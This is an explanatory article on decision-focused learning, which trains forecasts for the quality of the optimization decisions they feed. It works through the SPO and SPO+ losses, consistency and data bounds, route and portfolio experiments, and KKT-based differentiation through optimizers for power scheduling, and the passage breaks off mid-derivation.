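# Decision-focused learning: training forecasts on the quality of the decisions they lead to

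## What it means to train a forecast on the decisions it leads to

Decision-focused learning is a method for training predictive models whose forecasts go into an optimization problem. For example, a delivery company forecasts travel times to choose routes, and a grid operator forecasts demand to schedule generators. Ordinary training adjusts the model to bring its forecasts close to what later happened, whereas decision-focused learning adjusts it to improve the decisions made from those forecasts, even if the forecasts become less accurate. The method draws on machine learning and operations research, the mathematical study of choosing well under constraints. Most of the literature dates from 2017 or later, though the idea is about twenty years older.

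### The pipeline

Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial for researchers, writes the whole process as one chain:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; h(x) \;\rightarrow\; w^*(h(x)) \;\rightarrow\; c^\top w^*(h(x))$$

The context $x$ is whatever the decision-maker can observe beforehand, such as the weather or the hour. A predictive model $h$ turns the context into a forecast $h(x)$, such as a travel time for each road in a city. The optimizer $w^*$ takes the forecast and returns the feasible decision that would be best if the forecast were true, in this case the quickest route from depot to customer. A van then drives the route, and the actual travel times $c$ determine the route's realised cost.

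The usual arrangement is a two-stage pipeline. An analyst first trains the model for forecast accuracy, typically by minimising squared error, and then feeds its forecasts to an optimizer that had no part in the training. According to the survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023), this approach assumes that better predictions will give better decisions. A perfect forecast does give a perfect decision, but a much less complete forecast is often enough. When the cost is linear in the unknown quantities, as when a route's time is the sum of its roads' times, the best decision depends only on the average cost of each road given the context, so a model that gets those averages right can ignore the rest of the distribution. The two-stage approach runs into difficulty when the model gets the averages wrong.

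### Two roads

A simple example, adapted from Liu, has two roads to the same place. One always costs 1.0. The cost of the other varies, and today it is 1.2, but this is unknown when the choice is made. The optimizer compares 1.0 with the forecast cost of the uncertain road and picks the road with the lower figure.

A forecast of 0.9 for the uncertain road is only 0.3 below the true cost of 1.2, but it leads the driver to take that road when the fixed road costs 1.0. A forecast of 5.0 is 3.8 too high, but the driver correctly takes the fixed road. The decision loss, also called regret, is the true cost of the decision made from a forecast minus the lowest cost possible in hindsight. It is 0.2 for the forecast of 0.9 and zero for the forecast of 5.0. Squared error ranks the two forecasts in the opposite order, at 0.09 and 14.44.

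| Forecast for the uncertain road | Squared error | Road taken | Cost paid | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.21 | uncertain | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | uncertain | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | fixed | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5.0 | 14.44 | fixed | 1.0 | 0 |

The decision depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 1.0. Mandi and colleagues give a similar case with a knapsack that has room for only one of two items. Forecast values of 1.5 and 3 lead to the right choice, the second item. Forecasts of 2.5 and 2 have the same squared error but lead to the wrong choice. Raising the second item's forecast from 3 to 4 increases the error but doesn't change the choice.

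The table also shows why ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on the decision loss. Gradient descent trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. But changing the forecast from 0.9 to 0.91 leaves the loss at 0.2. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so it gives no direction for the adjustment. Much of the field's technical work therefore goes into surrogate losses, which are smoother functions that replace the decision loss during training.

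### Where the errors fall

An analyst who could always replace the forecast of 0.9 with one of 1.2 would have little need for decision-focused learning. The method is useful mainly when a model cannot be right everywhere. A model is misspecified when no version of it matches the process that produced the data, as when a straight line is fitted to a curved trend. In Liu's version of the two-road problem, the cost of the uncertain road depends on a feature that runs from 0 to 8, and the driver should switch roads when the feature is around 1. The least-squares line fits the points well but puts the switch at 4, so the driver takes the wrong road whenever the feature lies between 1 and 4. A second line fits the points worse but puts the switch in the right place, which gives near-optimal decisions.

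*Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe, 2018) makes the general point that every model makes errors and training determines where they fall. Training on squared error keeps the total small, regardless of which errors lead to worse decisions. Training on the decision loss tends to push errors into regions where the choice is obvious anyway, but it uses less of the information in the data. For example, observed costs of 5.0 and 1.2 both favour the fixed road, so a loss that depends only on the road taken makes little use of the difference between them. If the model family contains the true process, that difference is useful, and decision-focused training can learn more slowly than ordinary regression.

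Discarding this information also means that very different forecasts can do equally well on the decision loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, illustrate this with twenty observations of two roads with varying costs, using one straight line to predict each road's cost. The lines they obtain from the decision loss lead to no wrong choices on the training data, but they look nothing like the data. Any pair of lines that crosses between 0.8 and 0.9 on the horizontal axis would do equally well, so the data determine very little about the lines beyond roughly where they cross.

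A forecast is calibrated if each value it gives matches the average outcome when it gives that value. For example, over all the days with a forecast of 1.2, the cost averages 1.2. The decision loss does not enforce calibration. In the two-road problem, a model that forecast 5.0 on all of those days would still score perfectly.

Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that any forecaster joined to an optimizer is already a policy, meaning a rule that maps observed information to an action. This includes a two-stage pipeline, but there the forecaster is trained for accuracy, so its output also has to match the world. Decision-focused training scores only the action, which makes it unclear whether the forecaster's output is still a genuine forecast.

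### Origins and names

The idea goes back at least to *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion* (Bengio, 1997). Yoshua Bengio trained a small neural network to predict the returns of 35 Canadian stocks three months ahead, and ran its outputs through a hand-built trading rule. The squared error gradually fell during training, but the profits rose and fell. So he wrote a smooth version of the trading rule, fed the network's outputs into it, and trained the two together to maximise profit after transaction costs. Over a six-year test period, this gave an average return of 14.2% a year, compared with 9.7% for the network trained on squared error and 6.8% for buying and holding all the stocks. Some of the gain may come from the trading rule rather than the forecasts, because the profit-trained system also learned the rule's nine parameters.

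Bengio also argued for training on the financial criterion directly. Let $C_1$ be the squared error, $C$ the financial criterion and $\theta_1$ the parameters of the prediction network. Separate training stops where $\partial C_1/\partial\theta_1 = 0$, but $\partial C/\partial\theta_1$ is generally not zero there, so a further change in $\theta_1$ would still increase profit. He made this claim about a given training set, where it is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that profit would also increase on new data. He put "prediction" module in quotation marks and called its output the "desirability" of a stock, which suggests he didn't see it as an ordinary forecast.

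Kao, Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Directed Regression*, came to the problem from linear regression. Their motivating case is an advertiser who predicts the revenue from several classes of customer and then decides how many of each to reach. One way to choose the regression coefficients is ordinary least squares. Another is to pick the coefficients that would have made the decisions on past data cheapest. They take a weighted average of the two, and prove that under their assumptions the best weight on the decision-based coefficients is

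$$\lambda = \frac{N\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{N\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of observations, $\sigma_w$ the size of the noise and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ the strength of the relevant features that the regression leaves out. If it leaves out nothing, $\lambda$ is zero and least squares is best. As the omissions grow, or the data do, $\lambda$ moves towards 1. In simulations with 20 observations and 50 of the 60 relevant features, each pure method had an excess loss (the loss above the lowest achievable) about 20% higher than the blend. With all 60 features, least squares did as well as the blend. A good part of the later argument over when the method pays is already in that formula.

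Researchers introduced the current names soon after. In 2017 Elmachtoub and Grigas introduced "smart predict-then-optimize". "Smart" refers to the training; in use, their system still predicts first and then optimizes, like any other. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, called their approach task-based learning. They described Bengio's paper as a philosophical predecessor and said that virtually all the work following it had stayed in finance. Wilder and colleagues then proposed "decision-focused learning" as the name of a framework for discrete choices, such as matching applicants with housing.

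These names now mean the same thing for most purposes, as do "predict+optimize", "integrated learning and optimization" (the term Sadana and colleagues prefer) and "decision-aware learning", which *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) uses. Two expressions need care:

- "Predict-then-optimize", without the "smart", usually means the two-stage pipeline, as it does in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026). Mandi and colleagues use it for the problem itself, which one can attack in either way.
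- "End-to-end" sometimes refers to models that go from context to decision with no optimizer in between. Sadana and colleagues file those separately, under "decision rule optimization".

### Two questions

The examples so far may overstate how often training on decisions produces better ones, because they were built to show that a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (Mukherjee and Panda, 2026) gives one such example. A battery can buy a unit of electricity in one period and sell it in the next, at a total trading cost of 4. The actual prices are 5 and 10, and the forecast is 7 and 14. The forecast spread of 7 exceeds the trading cost, so the battery trades and earns 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. If the operator lowers the forecast of 14 to 10 because the regulator caps prices at 10, the mean squared error drops from 10 to 2. But the forecast spread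 drops to 3, which is less than the trading cost, so the battery stays idle and earns nothing.

Mukherjee and Panda tested five decision-focused variants on 1,158 days of Indian electricity prices, and a plain average of three statistical forecasts did better than all of them. Its lead over the best variant was small, about 0.7% of the profit available with perfect foresight, and they limit the finding to the implementations they tested. Even so, the result shows that training a forecast on decision quality doesn't guarantee better decisions.

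Training a forecast on decisions can make it a less accurate description of the world. Wilder and colleagues tested this in a simulated advertising problem, in which the aim was to pick the 10 of 100 channels that would together reach the most of 500 customers. The channels chosen using a simple network trained for accuracy reached about 46 customers. When the same network was trained on decisions, its choices reached about 73, but its mean squared error was some 17 times as large. (A random forest, a more flexible kind of model, had the lowest error of all and its choices reached 72, so accurate forecasts could also lead to good decisions here.) They then added up the decision-trained network's forecasts for each channel and compared the totals with the true ones. The two were closely correlated, with an $r^2$ of 0.94, but most of the true totals were below 1 and every forecast total was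 at least 13. An advertiser could safely use the forecast totals to rank the channels, but not to estimate numbers of customers.

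## Choosing a route: the SPO loss and a version that can be trained

Route-finding is the standard test problem in this field. The possible routes stay the same from day to day, and only the travel times are unknown. Elmachtoub and Grigas designed their method for problems of this kind, with unknown linear costs and known, fixed constraints. Other examples are assigning people to tasks and choosing a portfolio under a fixed limit on risk. The method also covers yes-or-no decisions, such as which items to pack, because the lowest linear cost over a set of separate points equals the lowest cost over the smallest convex shape around them.

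### The SPO loss

Let $c$ be the list of actual costs, one per road, and $\hat c$ the forecast. A decision $w$ has a 1 for each road on the route and a 0 for every other road, so $c^\top w$ is the cost of the route. With $w^*$ for the optimizer, as before, the SPO loss (short for "smart predict-then-optimize") is

$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

This is the decision loss from the two-road example, written for any number of roads. The second term is the lowest cost possible in hindsight, or $z(c)$ for short.

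If several routes tie for best under the forecast, Elmachtoub and Grigas calculate the loss using the one that turns out worst. If they used the one that turns out best, a model could always get zero loss by forecasting zero for every road, because all routes would then tie, including the one that is best in hindsight.

Liu shows that the loss is at most the size of the forecast error times the diameter of the feasible set, so a nearly perfect forecast guarantees a nearly perfect decision. But a forecast can have a large error and still lead to a nearly perfect decision.

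### Cones of equivalent forecasts

When the feasible set has flat sides, some corner always has the lowest linear cost. The cost vectors for which a given corner is best form a cone, a region made up of rays from the origin. Suppose a buyer can take or leave each of two items, and an item's "cost" is negative when it is worth having. The four possible decisions are the corners of a square, and their cones are the four quadrants of the plane. A choice between two roads of unknown cost gives two cones, which meet along the diagonal where the costs are equal. A grid of five by five junctions, on which drivers can only go south or east, has 40 roads and 70 routes from the northwest junction to the southeast one, so its 40-dimensional space of cost vectors divides into 70 cones.

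All forecasts in one cone lead to the same decision. As a function of the forecast, the loss is therefore constant inside each cone and can jump at the boundaries, which is why its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It also follows that multiplying the whole forecast by a positive number changes nothing. Forecasts of 1.0 and 0.9 for two roads lead to the same choice as forecasts of 2.0 and 1.8, so if a model forecasts both roads, the SPO loss cannot tell minutes from hours. (In the two-road example the fixed road's cost is known to be 1.0, which sets the scale. Doubling only the other forecast, from 0.9 to 1.8, does change the choice.)

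Training on this loss amounts to classification, in which the model assigns each context to a cone and the penalty for a mistake is the cost of the wrong decision. In the simplest case, with one unknown cost that is either +1 or −1, Elmachtoub and Grigas show that the SPO loss is the 0-1 loss, which counts wrong labels. Minimising the 0-1 loss is NP-hard in many cases, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for all inputs. The flat gradient is therefore only part of the difficulty, because training could be intractable even with a method that doesn't use gradients.

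### Building SPO+

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace the SPO loss with a larger function that is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that training a linear model on it cannot get stuck in a false minimum. They call it SPO+. The derivation starts from an identity. Let $W^*(\hat c)$ be the set of decisions that tie for best under the forecast. Each of them has the same forecast cost, $z(\hat c)$, so subtracting $\alpha \hat c^\top w$ and adding $\alpha z(\hat c)$ makes no difference, whatever the number $\alpha$:

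$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w \in W^*(\hat c)} \{c^\top w - \alpha \hat c^\top w\} + \alpha z(\hat c) - z(c)$$

Taking the maximum over the whole feasible set $S$ instead of just $W^*(\hat c)$ can only raise the value, so the result is an upper bound. The bound gets tighter as $\alpha$ grows and is exact in the limit, because a large $\alpha$ penalises decisions with above-minimum forecast cost too heavily for any of them to be the maximiser.

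They then set $\alpha = 2$. This loses nothing for linear models, since multiplying a linear model by a constant gives another linear model. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) likewise describes SPO+ as scale-invariant in linear regression. They choose 2 over any other positive number because, under conditions given below, the best forecast is then the average cost itself, not a multiple of it.

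What remains is the term $2z(\hat c)$, which spoils the convexity. The hindsight-best decision $w^*(c)$ is feasible, so its forecast cost $\hat c^\top w^*(c)$ is at least $z(\hat c)$. Substituting it gives

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w \in S}\{c^\top w - 2\hat c^\top w\} + 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) - z(c)$$

This substitution is the main approximation. It works well if the decision that was best in hindsight is also nearly best under the forecast, and poorly if the forecast is far off.

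SPO+ has kinks, so in place of a gradient it has a subgradient, which serves the same purpose in training:

$$2\big(w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat c - c)\big)$$

The vector $2\hat c - c$ equals $c + 2(\hat c - c)$, the actual costs plus twice the forecast error. The subgradient compares the best decision under the actual costs with the best decision under $2\hat c - c$. If the two decisions agree, the subgradient is zero and the model doesn't change. If they differ, the update raises the forecast costs of the roads that appear only in the second decision and lowers those of the roads that appear only in the first.

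SPO+ has the same structure. Collecting its terms gives $(2\hat c - c)^\top w^*(c) - z(2\hat c - c)$, which is the decision loss from taking $w^*(c)$, the best route in hindsight, if the costs had been $2\hat c - c$ instead of $c$.

### The safety margin

In the two-road example, the fixed road has a cost of 1.0 and the uncertain road has an actual cost of 1.2, so a forecast of 0.9 for the uncertain road is 0.3 too low. Doubling that error would lower the forecast to 0.6, which is 0.4 below the fixed road's cost, so SPO+ is 0.4. The true SPO loss is 0.2, the difference between the two actual costs.

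| Forecast for the uncertain road | Forecast with its error doubled | Decision loss | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.05 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.0 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 |

Below 1.1, SPO+ falls by 2 for every unit added to the forecast, so gradient descent raises the forecast. With a step size of 0.05, the forecast goes from 0.9 to 1.0 and then to 1.1, where it stops.

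A forecast of 1.05 already leads to the right road, but SPO+ stays positive until the forecast reaches 1.1, halfway between the switching point of 1.0 and the actual cost of 1.2. This provides a safety margin, so that doubling the forecast's error would not change the choice. The margin grows with the extra cost of taking the wrong road. If the uncertain road had cost 5.0, the forecast would have to reach 3.0. SPO+ therefore uses some of the information that the decision loss discards, such as the difference between observed costs of 1.2 and 5.0.

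Support vector machines, a method for sorting data into two classes, use a similar margin. They minimise the hinge loss, which is positive even for correct answers if they are too close to the boundary. When the SPO loss reduces to the 0-1 loss, SPO+ reduces to the hinge loss evaluated at twice the forecast.

The margin works in only one direction, so a forecast of 5.0 has zero SPO+ loss on a day when the road costs 1.2, and that day's data does nothing to correct the inflated forecast. When a forecast leads to the wrong route, SPO+ keeps growing as the forecast gets worse, while the decision loss stays at 0.2. A few badly missed days can therefore influence training more than their effect on decisions justifies.

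Training needs little beyond an ordinary solver. For each observation, the solver finds $w^*(c)$ once before training, then $w^*(2\hat c - c)$ each time training uses that observation. The solver can be a black box, such as a commercial package for whole-number problems. For linear models and feasible sets with flat sides, Elmachtoub and Grigas show how to write the entire training problem as one linear program.

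### When minimising SPO+ minimises the true loss

A surrogate is Fisher consistent if minimising it also minimises the true loss, given unlimited data and a model that is free to forecast anything. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove this for SPO+ under four conditions:

- In every context, the costs are distributed symmetrically around their average.
- The distribution is continuous, with some probability density everywhere.
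- The average costs have a single best decision.
- The feasible set has an interior, so it isn't flat in the space it occupies.

The best forecast under SPO+ is then the average cost given the context, as it is for squared error. A forecast of 5.0 has zero loss on a day when the road costs 1.2, but other days correct it. SPO+ pushes high forecasts down on days when the uncertain road costs little, and low forecasts up on days when it costs a lot. These effects balance when the road costs less than 1.0 as often as it costs more than $2\hat c - 1.0$. Suppose the cost averages 1.2 and is below 1.0 on 30% of days. By symmetry it is above 1.4 on another 30%, so the balance is at $2\hat c - 1.0 = 1.4$, or $\hat c = 1.2$.

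Without symmetry, the forecast that minimises the average SPO+ loss can lead to the wrong decision. Say the uncertain road costs 0.8 on four days out of five, and 3.0 on the fifth because of a jam. It averages 1.24, so the fixed road, which costs 1, is better. But the average SPO+ loss is lowest at a forecast of 0.9, so the driver takes the uncertain road, at an extra cost of 0.24 per trip on average. A model trained on squared error would forecast 1.24, which leads to the right choice. In this two-road setting, SPO+ in effect favours the road that is cheaper on most days and gives too little weight to rare, costly jams. Elmachtoub and Grigas give a more extreme counterexample, with two costs that each average 2 but are negative half the time. The forecast that minimises SPO+ is zero for both, which leaves all the decisions tied.

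Routes also fail the interior condition, though less seriously. Every route has the same start and end, so some changes to the costs affect all routes equally. With two roads, adding 1 to both costs changes neither the choice nor SPO+. So even with ideal data, SPO+ can recover only the difference between the two average costs, which is enough to choose a road but not to predict an arrival time.

The consistency result shows that in the ideal case, minimizing SPO+ leads to the best decisions, provided the costs are symmetric. This gives no reason to prefer SPO+ to ordinary regression, because squared error is also Fisher consistent and doesn't need symmetry. Elmachtoub and Grigas say that neither loss can be called better in advance. The theorem also assumes an unrestricted model, whereas the argument for decision-focused learning mainly concerns misspecified ones. A weighted average of SPO+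 and squared error is consistent under the same conditions as SPO+, which allows a compromise like the one Kao and colleagues made for regression.

Later extensions keep these conditions or add to them. *Smart Surrogate Losses for Contextual Stochastic Linear Optimization with Robust Constraints* (2025) adapts SPO+ to problems with uncertain constraints, and again assumes symmetric, continuous costs. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) finds that its variant is consistent only for some values of a parameter in the loss.

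### How much data it takes

Fisher consistency concerns exact minimisers, which no one has with finite data. In *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, Liu (Heyuan Liu, not the author of the tutorial) and Grigas (2021) asked what an approximate minimiser guarantees. "Calibration" in the title refers to the link between a surrogate and the true loss, not to calibrated forecasts.

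They found that symmetry and continuity are not enough. Suppose someone can bet for or against one of two things. Betting for the first costs about 9 or about −7 with equal probability, so it costs 1 on average, and betting against it gains 1. Betting either way on the second gains nothing on average. A forecast of 0 for the first cost and 1 for the second leads to a bet against the second. But the SPO+ loss of this forecast is almost the same as that of the correct one, and the difference shrinks towards zero as the costs cluster more tightly around 9 and −7. A model could therefore come arbitrarily close to minimising SPO+ and still make the wrong bet.

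To rule out such cases, Liu and Grigas require the costs to be spread out at least as much as a scaled-down normal distribution. For feasible sets with flat sides, keeping the average decision loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible then requires bringing SPO+ to within roughly $\varepsilon^2$ of its minimum. If the model can also represent the true average costs, the excess decision loss after training on $n$ observations shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving that bound takes 16 times as much data. *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method with Dependent Data* (2024) gets the same rate for time series, where each observation depends on earlier ones.

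For certain smoothly curved feasible sets and a different family of symmetric distributions, the required accuracy is of order $\varepsilon$. The rate then improves to $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the bound takes only four times the data. Training on squared error has a guarantee of order $n^{-1/2}$ even when the feasible set has flat sides. Liu and Grigas left open whether SPO+ could match that rate on flat-sided sets, so its slower rate there may come from the proof rather than the method.

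The constants are also large. The flat-sided result contains a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of unknown costs and is below $10^{-25}$ when there are 40. The theorem therefore gives the shape of the learning curve but no useful estimate of how much data a planner should collect.

A separate question is whether a model that made good decisions on its training data will go on making them. El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, bound the gap between the average decision loss in training and the average on new data. Their bound holds for any training method, including ordinary regression. For linear models with $p$ features and $d$ unknown costs, the main term is

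$$2\,\omega \sqrt{\frac{2dp \log(n K^2)}{n}}$$

where $K$ is the number of corners of the feasible set and $\omega$ is the largest decision loss possible. The number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of a network, so it matters that $K$ appears only inside a logarithm. For the 5×5 grid with 5 features and 5,000 observations, however, the term comes to about 2.3 times $\omega$, which rules out nothing. Getting it down to a tenth of $\omega$ would take nearly 4 million observations. The bound has to cover the worst possible distribution of costs, and in experiments far smaller samples have been enough.

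### The original experiments

The main experiment in the 2022 journal version used the 5×5 grid with simulated data. Each observation had 5 random features. Each road combined a random subset of them into a score $s$, and its average cost was

$$(s + 3)^{\text{deg}} + 1$$

The degree, deg, controls how far the true relation departs from a straight line. At degree 1, scores of −1, 0 and 1 give costs of 3, 4 and 5, which a linear model can match exactly. At degree 8, they give costs of 257, 6,562 and 65,537, which no straight line fits closely. In half of the settings, Elmachtoub and Grigas also multiplied each cost by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5.

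They compared linear models trained with SPO+, squared error or absolute error against random forests, which can fit curved relationships. The degree was 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the training set had 100, 1,000 or 5,000 observations. They ran 50 simulations of each combination and tested every model on 10,000 new observations. They measured the total decision loss as a share of the lowest possible total cost.

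At degrees 1 and 2 the three linear models did about equally well, with squared error slightly ahead when there was noise. From degree 4 upwards SPO+ was generally the best method, and its lead over squared error widened as the degree rose. Random forests were almost always the worst with 100 or 1,000 observations, but with 5,000 they roughly matched SPO+. This suggests that SPO+ was making up for the limits of a linear model, and that a more flexible model with enough data could perform about as well without being trained on decisions. Elmachtoub and Grigas present the losses as box plots and give no overall figure for the gain.

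Some of SPO+'s lead over squared error probably comes from squared error's sensitivity to outliers. At high degrees, a few enormous costs dominate the squared error. The model trained on absolute error, which is less sensitive to outliers but takes no account of routes, did better there. SPO+ still beat it at high degrees, so sensitivity to outliers can't explain the whole gain. The comparison with absolute error is the fairer measure of how much training on decisions adds.

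In the second experiment, the task was to choose a portfolio of 50 assets with a cap on overall risk. Elmachtoub and Grigas used degrees of 1, 4, 8 and 16, two levels of noise, and training sets of 100 and 1,000. The pattern was similar, but SPO+ needed higher degrees to outperform the other methods. This is at least partly because the formula for returns is much closer to linear at a given degree than the one for road costs.

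SPO+ also took longer to train. On the grid, one model took up to a second with 100 observations and between 1 and 15 minutes with 5,000, while the other methods took a few seconds. A portfolio model took three to five minutes, compared with less than a second for the others.

The preprint has an earlier version of the grid experiment, with 200 training observations, 3 features and mildly skewed noise. SPO+ was slightly worse than squared error at degree 1, probably because of overfitting, and similar or better at degree 2 and above. Sometimes it did not beat squared error on most trips, but it saved more on the trips where it did better than it lost on the others. This is some evidence that mild skew does little harm, though the noise was very different from the rare jams in the example above.

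Another experiment in the preprint involved assigning 10 tasks to 10 people. The advantage of SPO+ again grew large as the degree rose, and it was larger with 500 training observations than with 5,000. The journal version instead concludes that SPO+ becomes more valuable with more data. Both findings could be true in their own settings, but together they don't support a general rule about sample size.

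The experimenters simulated all of these data, using formulas that let them vary how misspecified the linear model was. The experiments are good evidence for the mechanism because the gain appears when the linear model becomes wrong and grows as it becomes more wrong. But the size of any practical benefit depends on how wrong a typical forecasting model is on a real road network, which these experiments can't show.

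Liu and Grigas later ran a portfolio experiment in which models could be trained directly on the true SPO loss. They required the 50 holdings to be diverse by constraining entropy, which measures how evenly the money is spread. This gives the feasible set a curved boundary, so a small change in the forecast moves the best portfolio slightly instead of making it jump from corner to corner. The loss then has useful gradients, though it still isn't convex. With linear models, all the methods performed about equally at degrees 1 and 2, and both SPO and SPO+ did much better than the prediction losses at higher degrees. With a small neural network, training directly on the SPO loss gave the best results at high degrees, and SPO+ was the best of the surrogates.

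## Scheduling power generation: passing gradients through an optimizer

SPO+ requires costs that are linear in the unknown quantities, as they are for routes. Power generation doesn't meet this requirement, because a shortage costs a grid operator much more than an excess. In 2017, Donti and colleagues used power generation as a test case and trained a demand forecast by differentiating through the optimizer, a method that works for many problems with curved costs.

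### The scheduling problem

The operator sets the output $z_i$ for each of the next 24 hours before knowing the demand $y_i$. The day's cost is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{24} \Big( 50\,[y_i - z_i]_+ + 0.5\,[z_i - y_i]_+ + \tfrac12 (z_i - y_i)^2 \Big)$$

where $[v]_+$ is $v$ if $v$ is positive and zero otherwise. Being one unit short for an hour costs 50.5, and being one unit over costs 1. Donti and colleagues call these penalties reasonable proxies for an operator's real costs, so savings in this experiment are not savings in dollars.

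Output can change by at most 0.4 units from one hour to the next, because generators can't speed up or slow down instantly. If demand is going to jump by 1.2 units at 7 a.m., output has to start rising by 5 a.m. to avoid a shortage, which wastes some power before the jump. The forecast for one hour therefore affects the schedule for the hours around it.

The demand data come from PJM, a regional grid in the United States, according to the code release by Donti, Amos and Kolter, *e2e-model-learning*. Seven years of data were used for training and the next 1.75 years for testing. A neural network with two hidden layers predicts the next day's demand from the past day's demand and temperature, the temperature forecast, and the calendar.

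The network outputs only the mean demand for each hour. Donti and colleagues treat demand as normally distributed around that mean, with a constant variance estimated from the model's errors. They knew this model was misspecified, since real demand isn't normal and is harder to predict at some times than others. They used it anyway because its assumptions are common in practice and keep the calculations simple.

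The normal distribution gives even the two-stage pipeline a safety margin. Without the squared term and the ramp limit, the optimal schedule would run short with probability 0.5/50.5, or about 1%, which puts output 2.3 standard deviations above the mean forecast. But the margin is the same every day, because the network can't change the standard deviation. Suppose mean demand is 10 and the model's standard deviation is 1, so output is 12.3. On a day when the true standard deviation is 2, output should be about 14.7. The network can reach that output by forecasting a mean of 12.3 instead of 10, which improves the schedule but makes the demand forecast less accurate.

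### Differentiating the optimality conditions

To learn such adjustments, training needs to know how the schedule changes when the forecast changes. A smaller problem shows how to calculate this. A generator with a capacity of 5 chooses its output $w$ to

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12 w^2 - \hat y w \quad \text{subject to } w \le 5$$

Adding the constant $\tfrac12\hat y^2$ turns the objective into $\tfrac12(w-\hat y)^2$, so the generator is trying to match the forecast demand $\hat y$.

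The first step is to write down the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold at the best decision. They use an extra variable $\lambda$, the multiplier, which measures how much a little more capacity would be worth:

$$w - \hat y + \lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda (w - 5) = 0, \qquad w \le 5, \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The second equation means that extra capacity is worth something only if the generator is already at its limit. With a forecast of 3, the solution is $w=3$ and $\lambda=0$. With a forecast of 7, it is $w=5$ and $\lambda=2$.

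The second step is to change the forecast by a tiny amount $d\hat y$ and require both equations to stay true:

$$dw + d\lambda = d\hat y, \qquad \lambda\,dw + (w-5)\,d\lambda = 0$$

These equations are linear in the unknown changes $dw$ and $d\lambda$, even though the original problem wasn't. At a forecast of 3, the second equation becomes $-2\,d\lambda = 0$, so $dw = d\hat y$ and the gradient of the decision with respect to the forecast is 1. At a forecast of 7, it becomes $2\,dw = 0$, so the gradient is 0. The gradient is likewise 1 for every forecast below 5 and 0 for every forecast above 5. At exactly 5, the decision has a kink and no single gradient.

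The last step is the chain rule. If actual demand is $y$, the true cost changes with output at a rate of $w - y$, and multiplying this by the gradient of the decision gives the gradient for the forecast. If the forecast is 3 and demand is 4, the result is $(3-4)\times 1 = -1$, so training raises the forecast. If the forecast is 7 and demand is 4, the generator runs at 5, which is too high, but the result is $(5-4)\times 0 = 0$, so training makes no correction for that day. Donti and colleagues start from a network already trained for accuracy, which should make training less likely to get stuck like this.

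Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, derived these equations for every convex quadratic program, meaning a problem with a bowl-shaped quadratic objective $\tfrac12 z^\top Q z + q^\top z$ and linear constraints $Gz \le h$ and $Az = b$. If the forecast enters only through $q$, the equations are

$$\begin{bmatrix} Q & G^\top & A^\top \\ D(\lambda)G & D(Gz-h) & 0 \\ A & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} dz \\ d\lambda \\ d\nu \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -dq \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

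where $D(\cdot)$ puts a vector on the diagonal of a matrix and $\nu$ holds the multipliers for the equality constraints. The generator example has $Q = 1$, $q = -\hat y$, $G = 1$ and $h = 5$.

An alternative is to record every iteration of the solver and differentiate through all of them, but this takes much more computation and is awkward with constraints. Using the KKT equations requires only the final solution and adds almost no computation, because the solver has already factorised nearly the same matrix to find that solution. Amos and Kolter wrote a solver that handles many small problems at once on a graphics processor, over 100 times faster than the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX.

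Averaging the penalties over a normal distribution gives a curve more complicated than a quadratic, so the generator scheduling problem isn't quite a quadratic program. Donti and colleagues solve a sequence of quadratic approximations until the schedule stops changing, then differentiate through the last one.

### Linear programs and the quadratic repair

This method relies on the curvature of the $\tfrac12 w^2$ term. Without that term, and with output restricted to between 0 and 5, the small problem becomes a linear program that minimises $-\hat y w$, where $\hat y$ acts as a profit per unit. The best output is 5 if the forecast is positive and 0 if it is negative, so the decision jumps at zero and is constant on either side.

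Wilder and colleagues say the failure occurs because zero curvature makes the KKT matrix singular, so it has no inverse. In this one-variable example, the matrix is singular only at the jump. Elsewhere the equations have a solution, but it is a gradient of zero, which doesn't help training either.

Their repair is to put some curvature back. They add a quadratic penalty on the decision, with a weight $\gamma$, so the example becomes

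$$\text{minimise } \gamma w^2 - \hat y w \quad \text{subject to } 0 \le w \le 5$$

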